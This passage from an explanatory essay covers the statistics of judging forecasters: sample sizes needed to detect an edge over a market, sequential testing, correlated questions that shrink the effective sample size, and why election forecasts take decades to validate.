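The right column depends on what the foundation plans to do. If it wants to adjust market prices in the adviser's direction, it only needs to know that the adviser's departures from the market contain some information. An adviser who does only as well as the market meets that standard, because the truth then lies, on average, halfway between the adviser's forecast and the market's. If the foundation wants to follow the adviser and ignore the market, it needs to know that the adviser beats the market, which takes the larger number of questions. With 40 questions and an adviser who correctly departs from the market by 10 points, the foundation has about a one in three chance of showing that the departures are more than noise, and one in six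 of showing that the adviser beats the market.

Larger departures need fewer questions in this table because the edge grows with the square of the departure, while the noise grows only in proportion to it. Scoring only the questions where an agent clearly disagrees with the crowd can therefore help, but only if the agent's large departures are as well founded as its small ones. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest this approach on the grounds that it would shrink the standard error, but by their own formula the standard error would grow.

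The table assumes events with probabilities near 50%, where departures of this size are possible. When an event is very likely or very unlikely, an adviser has little room to improve on the market. If the market probability is 5% and the adviser correctly forecasts 3%, the edge is 0.0004 per question, and establishing it takes about 1,800 questions.

Software can now supply this many questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,499 questions and resolve them several months later. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. If the first two models' forecasts typically differed by 15 percentage points, 1,499 independent questions would be enough to detect a gap of 0.01, so their 0.015 gap is unlikely to be luck.

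However, automation also introduces errors. Bosse and colleagues estimate that their system resolves about 95% of questions correctly. If the errors are random, only 59% of the events to which the adviser correctly assigns a 60% chance, against a market at 50%, will be recorded as happening. This cuts the measured edge from 0.01 to 0.008 and raises the number of questions needed from about 620 to about 970.

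### Checking the record as it grows

Because outcomes arrive one at a time, the foundation may want to check the record every month and stop once the evidence looks strong, rather than fix the number of questions in advance. With an ordinary test, this raises the chance of a false alarm above the 5% limit, because each check is another opportunity for one.

The log score can get around this problem. Each resolved question gives a ratio, which is the adviser's probability for the actual outcome divided by the baseline's. The ratios are multiplied together as questions resolve, and the logarithm of the product is the adviser's accumulated log-score advantage. In the coin example, every event that happens multiplies the product by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and every one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. MacKay connects this to the Kelly betting rule. Under that rule, a gambler who trusts the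 adviser and can bet at even odds should stake 20% of their money each time, and their money then grows and shrinks by the same factors.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) explains why such ratios work as evidence. They are e-values, numbers whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Here the hypothesis is that the baseline's probabilities are right. The product of independent e-values is also an e-value. If the baseline's probabilities are right, this product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it.

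How soon a good adviser reaches 20 to 1 depends on the expected log-score advantage per question. For an adviser who is exactly right, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$\text{KL}=q\ln\frac{q}{b}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-b}.$$

With *q* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, KL is 0.0201. The target is ln 20, or 3.00, so the adviser needs an average of about 3.00/0.0201 = 150 questions to reach it. About half the time 120 questions are enough, but an 80% chance of success takes about 220. A test whose length is fixed in advance needs only 155 questions for the same 80% chance, so being able to stop early means needing more questions in the unlucky cases.

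Reaching 20 to 1 refutes the claim that the adviser's departures from the baseline are noise, but it doesn't establish that the adviser is better than the baseline. If the two are equally good by the log score, the accumulated advantage drifts at random and will eventually reach any level. The method also penalizes overconfidence. If the true chance is 60% and the adviser says 70%, the expected advantage over a market at 50% is slightly negative, although both forecasts are off by 10 percentage points.

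Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, address the harder question of which forecaster has been better on average. They draw a band around the running average of the score difference, designed to have at least a 95% chance of containing the true average throughout the sequence. The method assumes no pattern in how the outcomes arise and needs only scores that stay within fixed limits, as Brier scores do. In a simulation with 10,000 events, their band never missed the true value, while an ordinary 95% interval, recalculated after each event, missed it at some point far more often than 5% of the time.

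They then applied the method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds. The odds were better by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 per game, and this became clear only after about 10,000 games. The formula for a fixed number of questions gives a similar order of magnitude. If the two sources typically differed by 5 percentage points, detecting an edge of 0.0016 would take about 6,000 games. The betting odds beat a constant forecast of 50% by only about 0.009, so there was little room to show skill.

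*Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) gives a related test of whether one forecaster is at least as good as another at every moment. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the other forecaster was better at some point. Choe and Ramdas illustrate this with a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse the rest of the week. Similarly, in real rain forecasts for Frankfurt, they found strong evidence that one statistical method had beaten another at some time between 2012 and 2017, but not that it had done so on average. A foundation choosing an adviser for the coming years will usually care about the average.

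These methods are harder to apply to long-running questions. The main guarantee covers forecasts whose outcomes are known before the next forecast is due, as with daily baseball games. AI questions often stay open together for months, and Choe and Ramdas say that constructing an equally good band for delayed outcomes is a challenging problem.

### How often the worse forecaster wins

In Metaculus' simulation, each of 1,000 runs drew 1,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and then drew an outcome from each. The four imperfect forecasters made random errors in the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), with standard deviations from 0.1 to 1. On this scale, moving from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much bigger change than moving from 50% to 55%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, forecasts were 6.5 percentage points from the true probability on average.

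In a contest of 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster had a better average log score than the perfect forecaster about 8% of the time. The forecaster with half as much noise did so about 24% of the time.

The variance calculation gives almost the same percentages. With log scores, the gap between the two possible values of the score difference equals the gap between the forecasters' log odds, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. By the same calculation, a two-sided test would need roughly 750 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the forecaster who wins 24% of the time from the perfect forecaster.

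A reader of the Metaculus study gave a simpler example. Suppose every event has a 45% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 45% while another says 55%. The second forecaster, who is less accurate, scores better if more than half of the events happen. The chance of this is 24% with 51 questions and still 8% with 201.

Since 4*q*(1 − *q*) is never more than 1, the standard error of the average difference is at most the typical difference between the two forecasters divided by √*n*. If they typically differ by 10 percentage points over 100 questions, the standard error is at most 0.01. MacKay's rule of thumb treats a lead of more than twice that, or 0.02, as good evidence of a real difference. By the same reasoning, most players' ranks in the 2010 York contest, which had 64 matches, were reliable only to within three to five places.

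The rule is good at preventing false claims, but it misses most real differences. If one of those two forecasters is exactly right, their expected lead is only 0.01, half of the 0.02 that the rule requires. After 100 questions, they have about a 16% chance of leading by at least 0.02. A lead below 0.02 is therefore weak evidence that two forecasters are equally good.

Real scores can be even noisier. Partway through its 2024 tournament, Metaculus calculated a 95% interval for the average head-to-head score of the bot that was then ahead of its professional forecasters. The score was based on the equivalent of at most 47 questions, and the interval ran from −14 to +28. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take more than 800 questions. Metaculus commented that tournaments are far noisier than most people, including its own staff, would guess.

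### Picking a winner from many contestants

In Aldous's tournament paradox, the winner of a 300-person contest was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant. This is surprising because in the same model, the more accurate of two people usually wins. The true probabilities in the model run from 5% to 95%, and a contestant with a typical error of 10 percentage points gives a forecast that is 10 points too high or too low at random. Over 100 questions, this contestant beats someone with a typical error of 15 points 78% of the time, and someone with a typical error of 20 points 92% of the time.

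MacKay's coin-flip example helps explain why the best forecaster may not win a large contest. Over 100 flips, the perfect forecaster's squared errors always add up to 25, while the total for someone who is always 10 percentage points off averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1. With 300 contestants, Aldous expects a few to score about three standard deviations below their expected total. The winning total is then about 23, which is lower than the perfect forecaster's 25.

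This depends on the contestants erring in different directions. When every contestant overestimates probabilities, the most accurate one has a comparatively good chance of winning, because the others' errors all hurt their scores whenever fewer events happen than expected. When half the contestants overestimate and half underestimate, the biased ones can again win through a lucky run of outcomes. In an AI tournament, the bullish contestants would overestimate and the bearish ones would underestimate.

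Testing many contestants at once makes false alarms more likely. Metaculus gives the example of tossing 100 fair coins five times each. About three will land heads every time, and anyone who looked only at those three would think they were biased. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% false-alarm rate by the number of contestants. With 300 contestants, the threshold rises from 1.645 to about 3.6 standard errors, and the number of questions needed to detect an edge of 0.02 rises from Foresight Arena's 350 to about 1,100.

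Choosing a forecaster on one set of questions and testing them on another avoids most of this problem. Metaculus planned to pick its best team of bots on questions that the professionals hadn't answered, and then compare that team with the professionals on the shared questions. The foundation could likewise shortlist advisers on last year's questions and test the favourite on this year's. The shortlisting may still pick someone lucky, but their luck won't carry over to the test.

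### Whether a difference too small to detect matters

Another reader of the Metaculus study suggested that if two forecasters are so close that 100 questions can't separate them, "maybe we don't care about the difference". The study's author replied that being consistently off by 10 percentage points does matter, and that standard tests have trouble detecting even that.

If the foundation must hire one of two advisers at the same price, it doesn't need a significant result and can hire whichever is ahead. Suppose one adviser always gives the true probability and the other is always 10 points off. After 100 questions on events with a 50% chance, the better adviser will be ahead about 84% of the time. Choosing the other worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01 per question, so the average loss from relying on the record is less than 0.002 per question. When the advisers are closer in skill,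 the record is less likely to identify the better one, but the foundation also loses less by choosing wrongly.

By contrast, replacing a free market price with a paid adviser makes sense only if the adviser's edge is worth the fee. After 100 questions, a typical test can miss edges that are worth a lot. An adviser who correctly gives 60% when the market price implies 50% has only about a 26% chance of demonstrating an edge over those questions. A gambler who followed that adviser at even odds, staking 20% of their money each time, would typically have multiplied it by more than seven.

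A small edge can also matter for decisions. Suppose one adviser gives each of a series of possible accidents a 1% chance and another correctly gives each 10%. The better adviser's edge is only 0.0081 per question, and a test on 100 such questions would fail to detect it nearly half the time. Yet anyone deciding how much to spend on preparing for an accident would want to know which adviser was right.

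## How many questions are needed when they share a driver

All these figures rest on the assumption that each outcome is independent evidence. But A's 40 bullish forecasts, which beat the market by 0.08 per question, were a single bet on the pace of AI. That pace is a common driver, a cause that moves many outcomes together. Survey statisticians face the same problem because people in the same household tend to give similar answers. Their formula for discounting such evidence works just as well for forecasting questions.

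### Effective sample size

Take *n* score differences, each with standard deviation *s*, and suppose that any two of them have the same correlation *r*. The variance of their sum is made up of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

$$ns^2+n(n-1)rs^2.$$

Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average difference:

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

If the questions were independent, the bracket would equal 1. The correlated average is therefore only as precise as an average over

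$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent questions. This number is the effective sample size. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, credit the formula to the statisticians Kish and Cochran, and apply it to language models that attempt the same problem many times.

As *n* grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.1, two events that each have a 50% chance turn out the same way 55% of the time, compared with 50% for independent events. Even at that correlation, 100 questions in one period count as only 100/10.9, or about 9, independent questions, and 1,000 count as 9.9. Bay and Yearick calculate that the tenth observation adds about a quarter of an independent one, and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth.

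A's 40 questions would count as about eight independent ones. The standard error of A's lead would be about 0.07, so the lead of 0.08 is barely more than one standard error.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) inverts the formula to find how many correlated observations match a given number of independent ones. At *r* = 0.1, it takes 9 questions to match 5 independent ones and 81 to match 9, and no number is enough to match 10. The correction doesn't always matter, though. In the paper's data on people's comparisons of chatbot answers, few people judged the same prompt, and allowing for correlation within prompts made almost no difference.

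Spreading the questions over time greatly increases the effective sample size. If 100 questions come from ten years with ten questions each, and the years are independent, each year's questions are equivalent to 10/1.9, or 5.3, independent questions, and the whole record is equivalent to about 53.

| Correlation | 100 questions in one year | Ten questions in each of ten independent years | Ceiling for one year |
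|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 69 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 53 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 36 | 5 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which nobody would notice by looking at the outcomes, halves the value of 100 questions in one year.

An adviser who correctly departs from the market by 10 points needs about 620 independent questions for an 80% chance of showing an edge. If *r* is 0.1 and the foundation can score 100 questions a year, collecting the equivalent takes about 68 years. Even with unlimited questions each year, it would take 62 years. If an ordinary test at the 5% level ignores the correlation, an adviser with no edge would pass it roughly 30% of the time on 100 questions from a single year.

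### The correlation that counts

In these formulas, *r* is the correlation between score differences, which can be quite unlike the correlation between outcomes. The outcome *x* enters a score difference only through the term 2(*p* − *b*)*x*, where *p* is the adviser's probability and *b* the baseline's. For two questions with outcomes *X*₁ and *X*₂, the covariance of the score differences is therefore

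$$4(b_1-p_1)(b_2-p_2)\,\text{Cov}(X_1,X_2).$$

Suppose the market probability is 50% both for a benchmark score passing 80% and for a company doubling its revenue, and the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, or a covariance of 0.025. Each score difference has a variance of 0.04 whether A forecasts 70% or 30%. If A forecasts 70% on both, departing from the market in the same direction, the score differences have a covariance of 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.004, and their total has a variance of 0.088. If A departs in opposite directions, with 70% on the benchmark and 30% on the revenue, the covariance is −0.004 and the variance of the total is 0.072. The variance would be 0.080 if the outcomes were independent.

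Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations cancels the size of the departures. If the adviser departs from the baseline in the same direction on both questions, the correlation between the score differences equals the correlation between the outcomes. If the directions are opposite, its sign flips. The same holds for the log score because its difference is a constant plus a multiple of the outcome.

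An adviser who is above the market on some questions and below it on others has thus partly hedged against the driver. If all departures are equally large and *k* is the number above the market minus the number below it, the effective sample size becomes

$$\frac{n}{1-r+rk^2/n}.$$

| Of 100 questions in one year, adviser above the market on | Effective sample size at *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9 |
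| 90 | 14 |
| 75 | 29 |
| 60 | 77 |
| 50 | 111 |

Two advisers can answer the same 100 questions with equally large departures, yet one record can be equivalent to 9 independent questions and the other to 111. The first adviser is bullish on every question. For the second, a fast year helps on half the questions and hurts on the other half, so part of the noise cancels and the effective number rises above 100. The second adviser could show an edge of 0.01 in under six years, while the first would need 68.

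But the two records measure different abilities. The hedged adviser's record shows skill at judging AI questions relative to one another, such as seeing that benchmarks will rise faster than the market expects and revenues more slowly. If the foundation mainly wants to know whether AI will speed up, that record is little help, however many questions it contains. The bullish record is relevant to the pace of AI, but it amounts to very few observations.

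This holds however a question is worded. A yes to "Will the release slip past June?" means slow progress, so an adviser who expects fast progress gives it a lower probability than the market does. The departure from the market changes sign, but so does the outcome's correlation with the other questions, so the covariance stays positive. Before counting departures, the foundation should reverse questions like this one so that yes always means fast progress.

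Scoring against a baseline removes some of the driver's effect. Suppose the market puts every event at 70% and A puts every event at 80%, and slower progress lowers the share of events that happen by 10 percentage points. A's Brier score gets worse by 0.06 and the market's by 0.04, so A's lead falls by only 0.02. The comparison cancels the part of the bet on fast progress that A shares with the market and leaves the part on which they disagree.

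### A fast year or a slow year

A simple model shows how a single driver can make a forecaster who knows nothing look skilled. Each year is fast or slow with equal probability. Each AI question resolves yes with probability 0.7 in a fast year and 0.3 in a slow year. Given the type of year, the outcomes are independent. Nobody can predict the type of year, so the best forecast for every question is 0.5, which is also the baseline forecast. The adviser always forecasts 0.6.

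When a question resolves yes, the adviser gains 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09. When it resolves no, the adviser loses 0.6² − 0.5² = 0.11. The adviser's average edge per question is 0.7 × 0.09 − 0.3 × 0.11 = +0.03 in a fast year and 0.3 × 0.09 − 0.7 × 0.11 = −0.05 in a slow year. Averaged over both kinds of year, the edge is −0.01, which is the penalty for being 10 points away from the right answer.

Suppose the first year is fast and the foundation scores 100 questions. Each question's score difference takes one of two values 0.2 apart, so the standard deviation within the year is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.092. If the questions are treated as independent, the standard error of the average difference is 0.0092.

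| 100 questions | Fast year | Slow year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of yes | 70% | 30% |
| Expected average score difference | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Standard error, assuming independence | 0.0092 | 0.0092 |
| Average divided by standard error (t-statistic) | 3.3 | −5.5 |

With independent questions, a t-statistic of 3.3 would come up by luck about once in 2,000 times. But in this model the adviser passes the usual 5% test in more than nine fast years out of ten, and so in nearly half of all years. Asking more questions makes the test more misleading, because with 1,000 questions the t-statistic in a fast year would be about 10.

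Bay and Yearick give the correlation produced by a hidden shared rate as the variance of the rate divided by *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the overall chance of a yes. Here the rate is always 0.2 away from 0.5, so the correlation *r* is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16, and 100 questions count as about 6 independent ones. The standard deviation of a score difference over both kinds of year is 0.1, so the correct standard error is 0.1/√5.9, or 0.041. The lead of 0.03 is 0.7 standard errors above zero.

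The foundation can't discover this from the 100 scores, because within a fast year they scatter just as independent scores would. It would need scores from a slow year to see how far the average can swing. The t-statistic of 3.3 is valid evidence that the adviser would also beat the baseline on further questions from the same fast year, but the foundation is hiring the adviser for future years.

### Block correlation

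Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, ask when a contest with correlated questions can pick out a good forecaster. They begin with extreme cases. If all the events are perfectly correlated, either all happen or none do, so the organiser learns only as much as from one event. If the events fall into blocks of ten, with perfect correlation inside each block and none between blocks, 1,000 events are as informative as 100 independent ones, and a long enough contest will pick out a good forecaster.

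A third case closely resembles the fast and slow years. All events have the same probability, either 1/4 or 3/4 with equal chance, and they are independent once that probability is fixed. Before it is fixed, the right forecast for each event is 1/2. But if one rival always says 1/4 and another always says 3/4, one of them will look better than a forecaster who always says 1/2. The researchers use this case to reject entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, as a guide to how informative a contest is. The entropy is high because the individual outcomes are varied and hard to predict, but only one underlying event matters, namely which probability was drawn.

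They therefore define their own measure, (*b*, *c*)-block correlation. (Here *b* is a block size, not the baseline.) Each event must have a block of at most *b* events, including itself, that may influence it to any degree. Learning the outcomes of all the events outside the block must change the event's probability by less than *c*. Blocks can overlap. Among AI questions, a block might hold everything that depends on one laboratory's next model, such as its release date, its benchmark scores and the company's revenue. The general pace of AI would influence each question from outside its block, and *c* limits how large that influence may be.

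Their main theorem gives a number of events that is enough to choose well. The other symbols are

- *n*, which in this theorem is the number of forecasters
- *m*, the number of events
- *ε*, the largest acceptable gap between the winner and the best forecaster, measured as a difference in expected Brier score
- *δ*, the acceptable probability of choosing someone outside that gap.

If *c* is no more than *ε*/20, it is enough to have

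$$m\ge\frac{400\,b^2\ln(8n/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For independent events, the sufficient number grows in proportion to log(*n*)/*ε*². For events in blocks of size *b*, it grows in proportion to *b*² log(*n*)/*ε*², so blocks of ten multiply it by 100. The theorem applies to a contest that draws its winner by lottery, with each forecaster's chance growing exponentially with their total score, which weakens the incentive to exaggerate.

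These are upper bounds, so far fewer events may be enough. For two forecasters, a gap of 0.02 and an 80% chance of success, the formula gives about 4.4 million events even when all are independent, whereas the ordinary calculation for advisers who typically differ by 20 points gave about 620. The constant of 400 is therefore too large to use in planning a contest. The rate at which the number grows is more useful, and for independent events it can't be improved. An earlier paper by Frongillo and others, *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021), proves that in the worst case every contest needs at least some multiple of log(*n*)/*ε*² events.

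It is unknown whether a contest ever needs the full factor of *b*². Perfectly correlated blocks of ten require ten times as many events, and blocks of ten at *r* = 0.1 require only 1.9 times as many. In the longer version of their paper, Frongillo and colleagues (2023) compare their bound on chance variation with an example made of perfectly correlated blocks and find the bound too wide by a factor of √*b*, which accounts for the difference between *b* and *b*² in the number of events. They leave open whether a better proof could remove this difference or whether some other pattern of correlation produces as much chance variation as the bound allows.

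The condition on *c* is a bigger obstacle for AI questions. With a gap of 0.02, *c* can be at most 0.001, so knowing how every question outside the block turned out must not shift a probability by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the model of fast and slow years, a few dozen outcomes reveal the type of year, which shifts the probability of every remaining question by 20 points. The theorem doesn't cover this case unless one block contains nearly all the questions, and then the required number exceeds the number available. The proof relies on the limit on *c* because an influence from outside the blocks can push all the outcomes the same way, and the resulting error doesn't average out over a long contest as chance variation inside the blocks does.

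*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) finds that when the highest score wins, contestants still have reason to misreport their beliefs, even if there are many events. Because single outcomes are so noisy, *WOMAC* (2025) proposes scoring experts against an estimate of the true probabilities built from the experts' own predictions. This might keep one year of fast AI progress from deciding a contest, but it might also give little credit to an expert who rightly disagrees with everyone else about the pace of AI.

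### Was the fast year predictable?

The fast-year model assumed that nobody could predict a fast year. A bullish adviser will object that they did predict it, and that 0.6 was closer to the truth than 0.5. Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their third case, where they count the forecaster who says 1/2 as the best, although someone with outside information might have known that the probability was 3/4. Their guarantees rely on treating everything knowable as part of the true probabilities and only the rest as chance.

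The outcomes of one year can't settle this dispute. The foundation needs years of both kinds, and forecasts that changed with them.

Suppose an adviser gives a probability of 0.6 before years they expect to be fast and 0.4 before years they expect to be slow. Each year then tests one prediction. Someone who guesses at random has a 3% chance of being right five years running, so even an adviser who is never wrong needs five years to reach the usual 5% level. An adviser who is right three times out of four, which would be extremely valuable, needs about 23 years to have an 80% chance of reaching that level.

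### Years that resemble one another

The figure of 53 for ten years of ten questions is based on the assumption that each year's pace is independent of the last. AI progress often depends on things that last more than a year, such as investment in computing or a training method that keeps producing gains. If fast years tend to follow fast years, ten years provide fewer than ten independent tests of a view on the pace.

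Frongillo and colleagues describe a simple form of persistence, the sticky random walk, in which each outcome repeats the previous one with a fixed probability above one half. Suppose the type of year follows this pattern, and questions in the same year have a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size can still be calculated because, as Bay and Yearick point out, the formula holds for uneven correlations if *r* is the average over all pairs.

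| Chance that a year is of the same type as the last | Effective size of ten years with ten questions each |
|---|---|
| 50% (independent years) | 53 |
| 75% | 29 |
| 90% | 16 |
| 100% | 9 |

In the last row, ten years of questions are worth no more than 100 questions from a single year.

Persistence does less harm if forecasters learn from it. After a fast year, attentive traders and advisers both expect another and raise their probabilities, so only new surprises separate the adviser from the market. Forecasters can't make this adjustment on questions they all answered at the start of the decade. The benefit is also lost if the market adjusts slowly, because a permanently bullish adviser can then beat it year after year. That edge is real while it lasts, but a run of wins within one long boom is little evidence of what will happen when the boom ends.

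Economists face a similar problem when they compare two organisations that forecast growth in many countries every year. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, treat each score difference as the sum of a fixed advantage, the effect of shocks that hit many countries at once, and noise specific to one country and year. They stress that dependence between countries matters only if it carries over into the score differences. When it does, precision improves with the square root of the number of years, because adding countries reduces the local noise but not the effect of the shared shocks.

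They simulated 2,000 records in which the two forecasters were equally good but the score differences were strongly correlated (about 0.6, by their settings). With ten periods, a test that assumed independence had a false-alarm rate of 48% with ten countries and 80% with 100, when it should have been 5%. Extending the record to 100 periods barely changed either rate, because the test still underestimated its standard error by the same factor. They also ran a test that allowed for shared shocks, in effect by averaging the score differences within each period and then measuring how much those averages varied. With ten periods, its false-alarm rate was about 10% with ten countries and 8% with 100. With 100 periods, both rates were close to 5%.

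Akgun and colleagues then compared growth forecasts by the OECD and the IMF for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. This gave 551 pairs of forecasts, but from only 19 years. The score differences clearly moved together across countries, especially around the financial crisis. In 13 countries, the OECD tended to do better in 2008 and the IMF did better during the recovery. A comparison limited to either period could have found one forecaster better, but over the whole record the difference was small and statistically insignificant.

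Fortunately, the score differences in the same data showed no significant correlation from one year to the next. Both organisations issue new forecasts every summer, so they can adjust for the previous year's surprise. Score differences in an AI forecasting record might also be uncorrelated if new forecasts are made each year, but they would be correlated if the market and the adviser both kept fixed views about the pace of AI.

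### More forecasters and more versions of a question

Epoch AI's survey had 421 participants and ten questions with usable outcomes, which makes up to 4,210 scored forecasts but only ten outcomes. On any single question, the difference between each adviser's score and the baseline's is a constant plus a multiple of the same outcome. The differences are therefore perfectly correlated for any two advisers who both forecast above the baseline. If a thousand bullish advisers beat the baseline in a year of fast AI progress, that is no more evidence of foresight than if one did.

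Adding participants makes it harder to pick the best forecaster, though it makes a group's beliefs easier to estimate, and averaging over more people removes individual quirks. In the bound for block correlation, going from 2 contestants to 300 roughly doubles the number of events sufficient to pick the best. A shared driver also means the winner needs much less luck. An ordinary forecaster needs many lucky guesses to come first on 100 independent questions, but when the pace of AI decides most of the questions, one lucky guess about that pace is enough, and many of the 300 contestants will have made it.

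Software makes it easy, and therefore tempting, to multiply questions. A question writer can turn one benchmark question into five by asking whether the score will pass 78%, 79%, 80%, 81% or 82%. If such variants have a correlation of 0.9, 100 questions made from 20 unrelated topics with five variants each are equivalent to about 22 independent questions. Builders of safety tests for AI models have the same problem because they often produce many prompts from a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) includes a calculation in which 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 reduce the effective sample to about 29% of the nominal one.

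Near-duplicates can make a record less informative. Suppose the foundation has 20 unrelated questions, and someone adds 20 close copies of one of them. That topic now has more than half the weight in the average score. If the copies always resolve the same way, and the adviser and the market each give them all the same forecast, the effective sample size falls from 20 to about 3.5. Frongillo and colleagues suggest that giving each block the same weight may be better when blocks differ in size. Here, that would bring the effective sample size back to 20.

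## Elections and weather: many outcomes, few independent events

Copies of one question add little to a record because they all resolve together, and state results in an American presidential election have a similar problem. Fifty states and the District of Columbia each pick a winner, but these are not 51 independent tests of a forecaster, because polling errors tend to favour the same party nearly everywhere. In 2024, the most likely outcome in the forecasting site Split Ticket's (2024) model was that one candidate would sweep all seven swing states, and Donald Trump did. If the seven had been independent coin flips, the chance of a sweep by either candidate would have been 1.6%.

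The fullest study of how having few independent events affects a forecasting record is Grimmer, Knox and Westwood's *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (2024). They conclude that voters and scientists are decades to millennia away from knowing how good the forecasts are.

### Beating a coin

Their first calculation uses deliberately generous assumptions. Elections are independent, a forecaster has the same chance of naming the winner each time, and a pundit flips a coin. The calculation gives the number of elections needed for the forecaster to have a 95% chance of having called more winners than the pundit.

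| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The 75% row matches the record of the website FiveThirtyEight, which had correctly called three of the previous four elections. After one election, a forecaster with that accuracy has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit, a 12.5% chance of being behind and a 50% chance of being tied.

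A 95% chance of being ahead is a different standard from 80% power in a test at the 5% significance level. The two require similar numbers of elections here because the pundit's luck adds noise that is absent from a test against a known rate of 50%. That test needs about 23 elections to detect 75% accuracy with 80% power.

Grimmer and colleagues also consider an "oracle" that always states the favourite's true chance of winning, which they set at 89% in every election, FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. To have a 95% chance of a better Brier score, the oracle needs seven elections against a forecaster who always says 50%, 25 against one who says 70%, 123 against one who says 80%, and 647, or 2,588 years, against one who says 85%. Detecting the oracle's advantage over the 85% forecaster with 80% power would take about 1,500 elections.

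They also report that the average absolute error gives identical results, which can't be right. Absolute error is not a proper score, and with it the oracle would need only about three elections to beat the 50% forecaster. The published figures are consistent with the Brier score.

### Simulated elections with linked states

Scoring forecasters on state results provides only limited extra evidence of skill, because calls in the same election are correlated. Grimmer and colleagues derive the variance of a forecaster's hit rate under this correlation and find the same limit on the number of independent outcomes as the formula for effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.1, the 51 contests count as about 8.5 independent ones. Three thousand counties would add little, especially as their results are probably more strongly correlated than state results.

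To see how much state results help in practice, they took FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drew whole electoral maps from it, which preserved the model's correlations between states. They simulated 40,000 histories of 1,000 elections each. The oracle was FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast. They compared it with the 2020 forecasts of *The Economist* and the site The Cycle, a forecast based on the prediction market PredictIt, and FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast. Each forecast stayed the same in every election. The table shows how many elections it took for the oracle's lead to become reliable at the 95% level.

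| Rival to the oracle | State Brier score | State winners called | Electoral votes, squared error | Electoral votes, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight 2016 | 14 | 27 | 29 | 39 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 55 | 529 | 653 |
| *The Economist* | 21 | 317 | 302 | Over 1,000 |
| PredictIt | 22 | 23 | 33 | 44 |

So even with the quickest measure, it takes 56 to 88 years, and 714 to 1,122 state results, to tell a perfect forecaster from an imperfect one. It takes 14 elections to detect even a forecast reused from another election with different candidates.

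Moving from the state Brier score to winners called makes little difference for PredictIt but multiplies the wait for *The Economist* by 15. Counting winners ignores how confident each forecaster was, so rivals who mostly lean the same way are hard to separate. The electoral vote total keeps more detail than a bare call, but there is only one total per election. (The absolute-error column needs some caution. The oracle states its average expected total, whereas absolute error rewards the median, so the oracle has no guaranteed advantage on that measure.)

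These rivals are constructed to do worse, so the table doesn't show which of the real forecasts was best. Its time estimates are also optimistic, because polls, parties and models change between elections, and a forecaster who is ahead under one set of conditions may fall behind under another.

A better average score across states doesn't guarantee a better national forecast, because a few large swing states decide the result. A forecaster can score slightly better on dozens of safe states but worse on the swing states. The foundation could make the same mistake by hiring an adviser for a good average score on 40 questions when its plans depend on three of them.

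The method that looks more accurate has changed between elections, as one would expect with so little data. Grimmer and colleagues compared forecasts based on polls with forecasts based on "fundamentals", such as economic growth, which are usually made weeks or months ahead. The poll-based forecasts came closer to the national vote share in 2008 and 2012, and the fundamentals-based ones came closer in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the average error was 0.9 percentage points for the poll-based forecasts and 1.0 for the fundamentals-based ones.

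### The information in a margin

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on *The Economist*'s forecasts, accepts the mathematics but thinks the comparison with a coin overstates the case. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (Gelman, 2024) objects that forecasters predict vote margins as well as winners. In 1984, a good model could predict that Ronald Reagan would get roughly 60% of the two-party vote. Scoring that forecast as one correct call gives it the same weight as a lucky guess in a tied race.

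Scoring the predicted margin, not just the winner, can reduce the number of elections needed to show skill. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a forecaster's predicted margins are typically 8 points from a tie, the forecaster's errors are typically 3 points, and both follow a bell curve. This forecaster picks about 89% of winners and needs nine elections for a 95% chance of beating the coin-flipper. Four elections are enough for the same chance of beating a rival who always predicts a tie, if both are scored on squared error in the margin.

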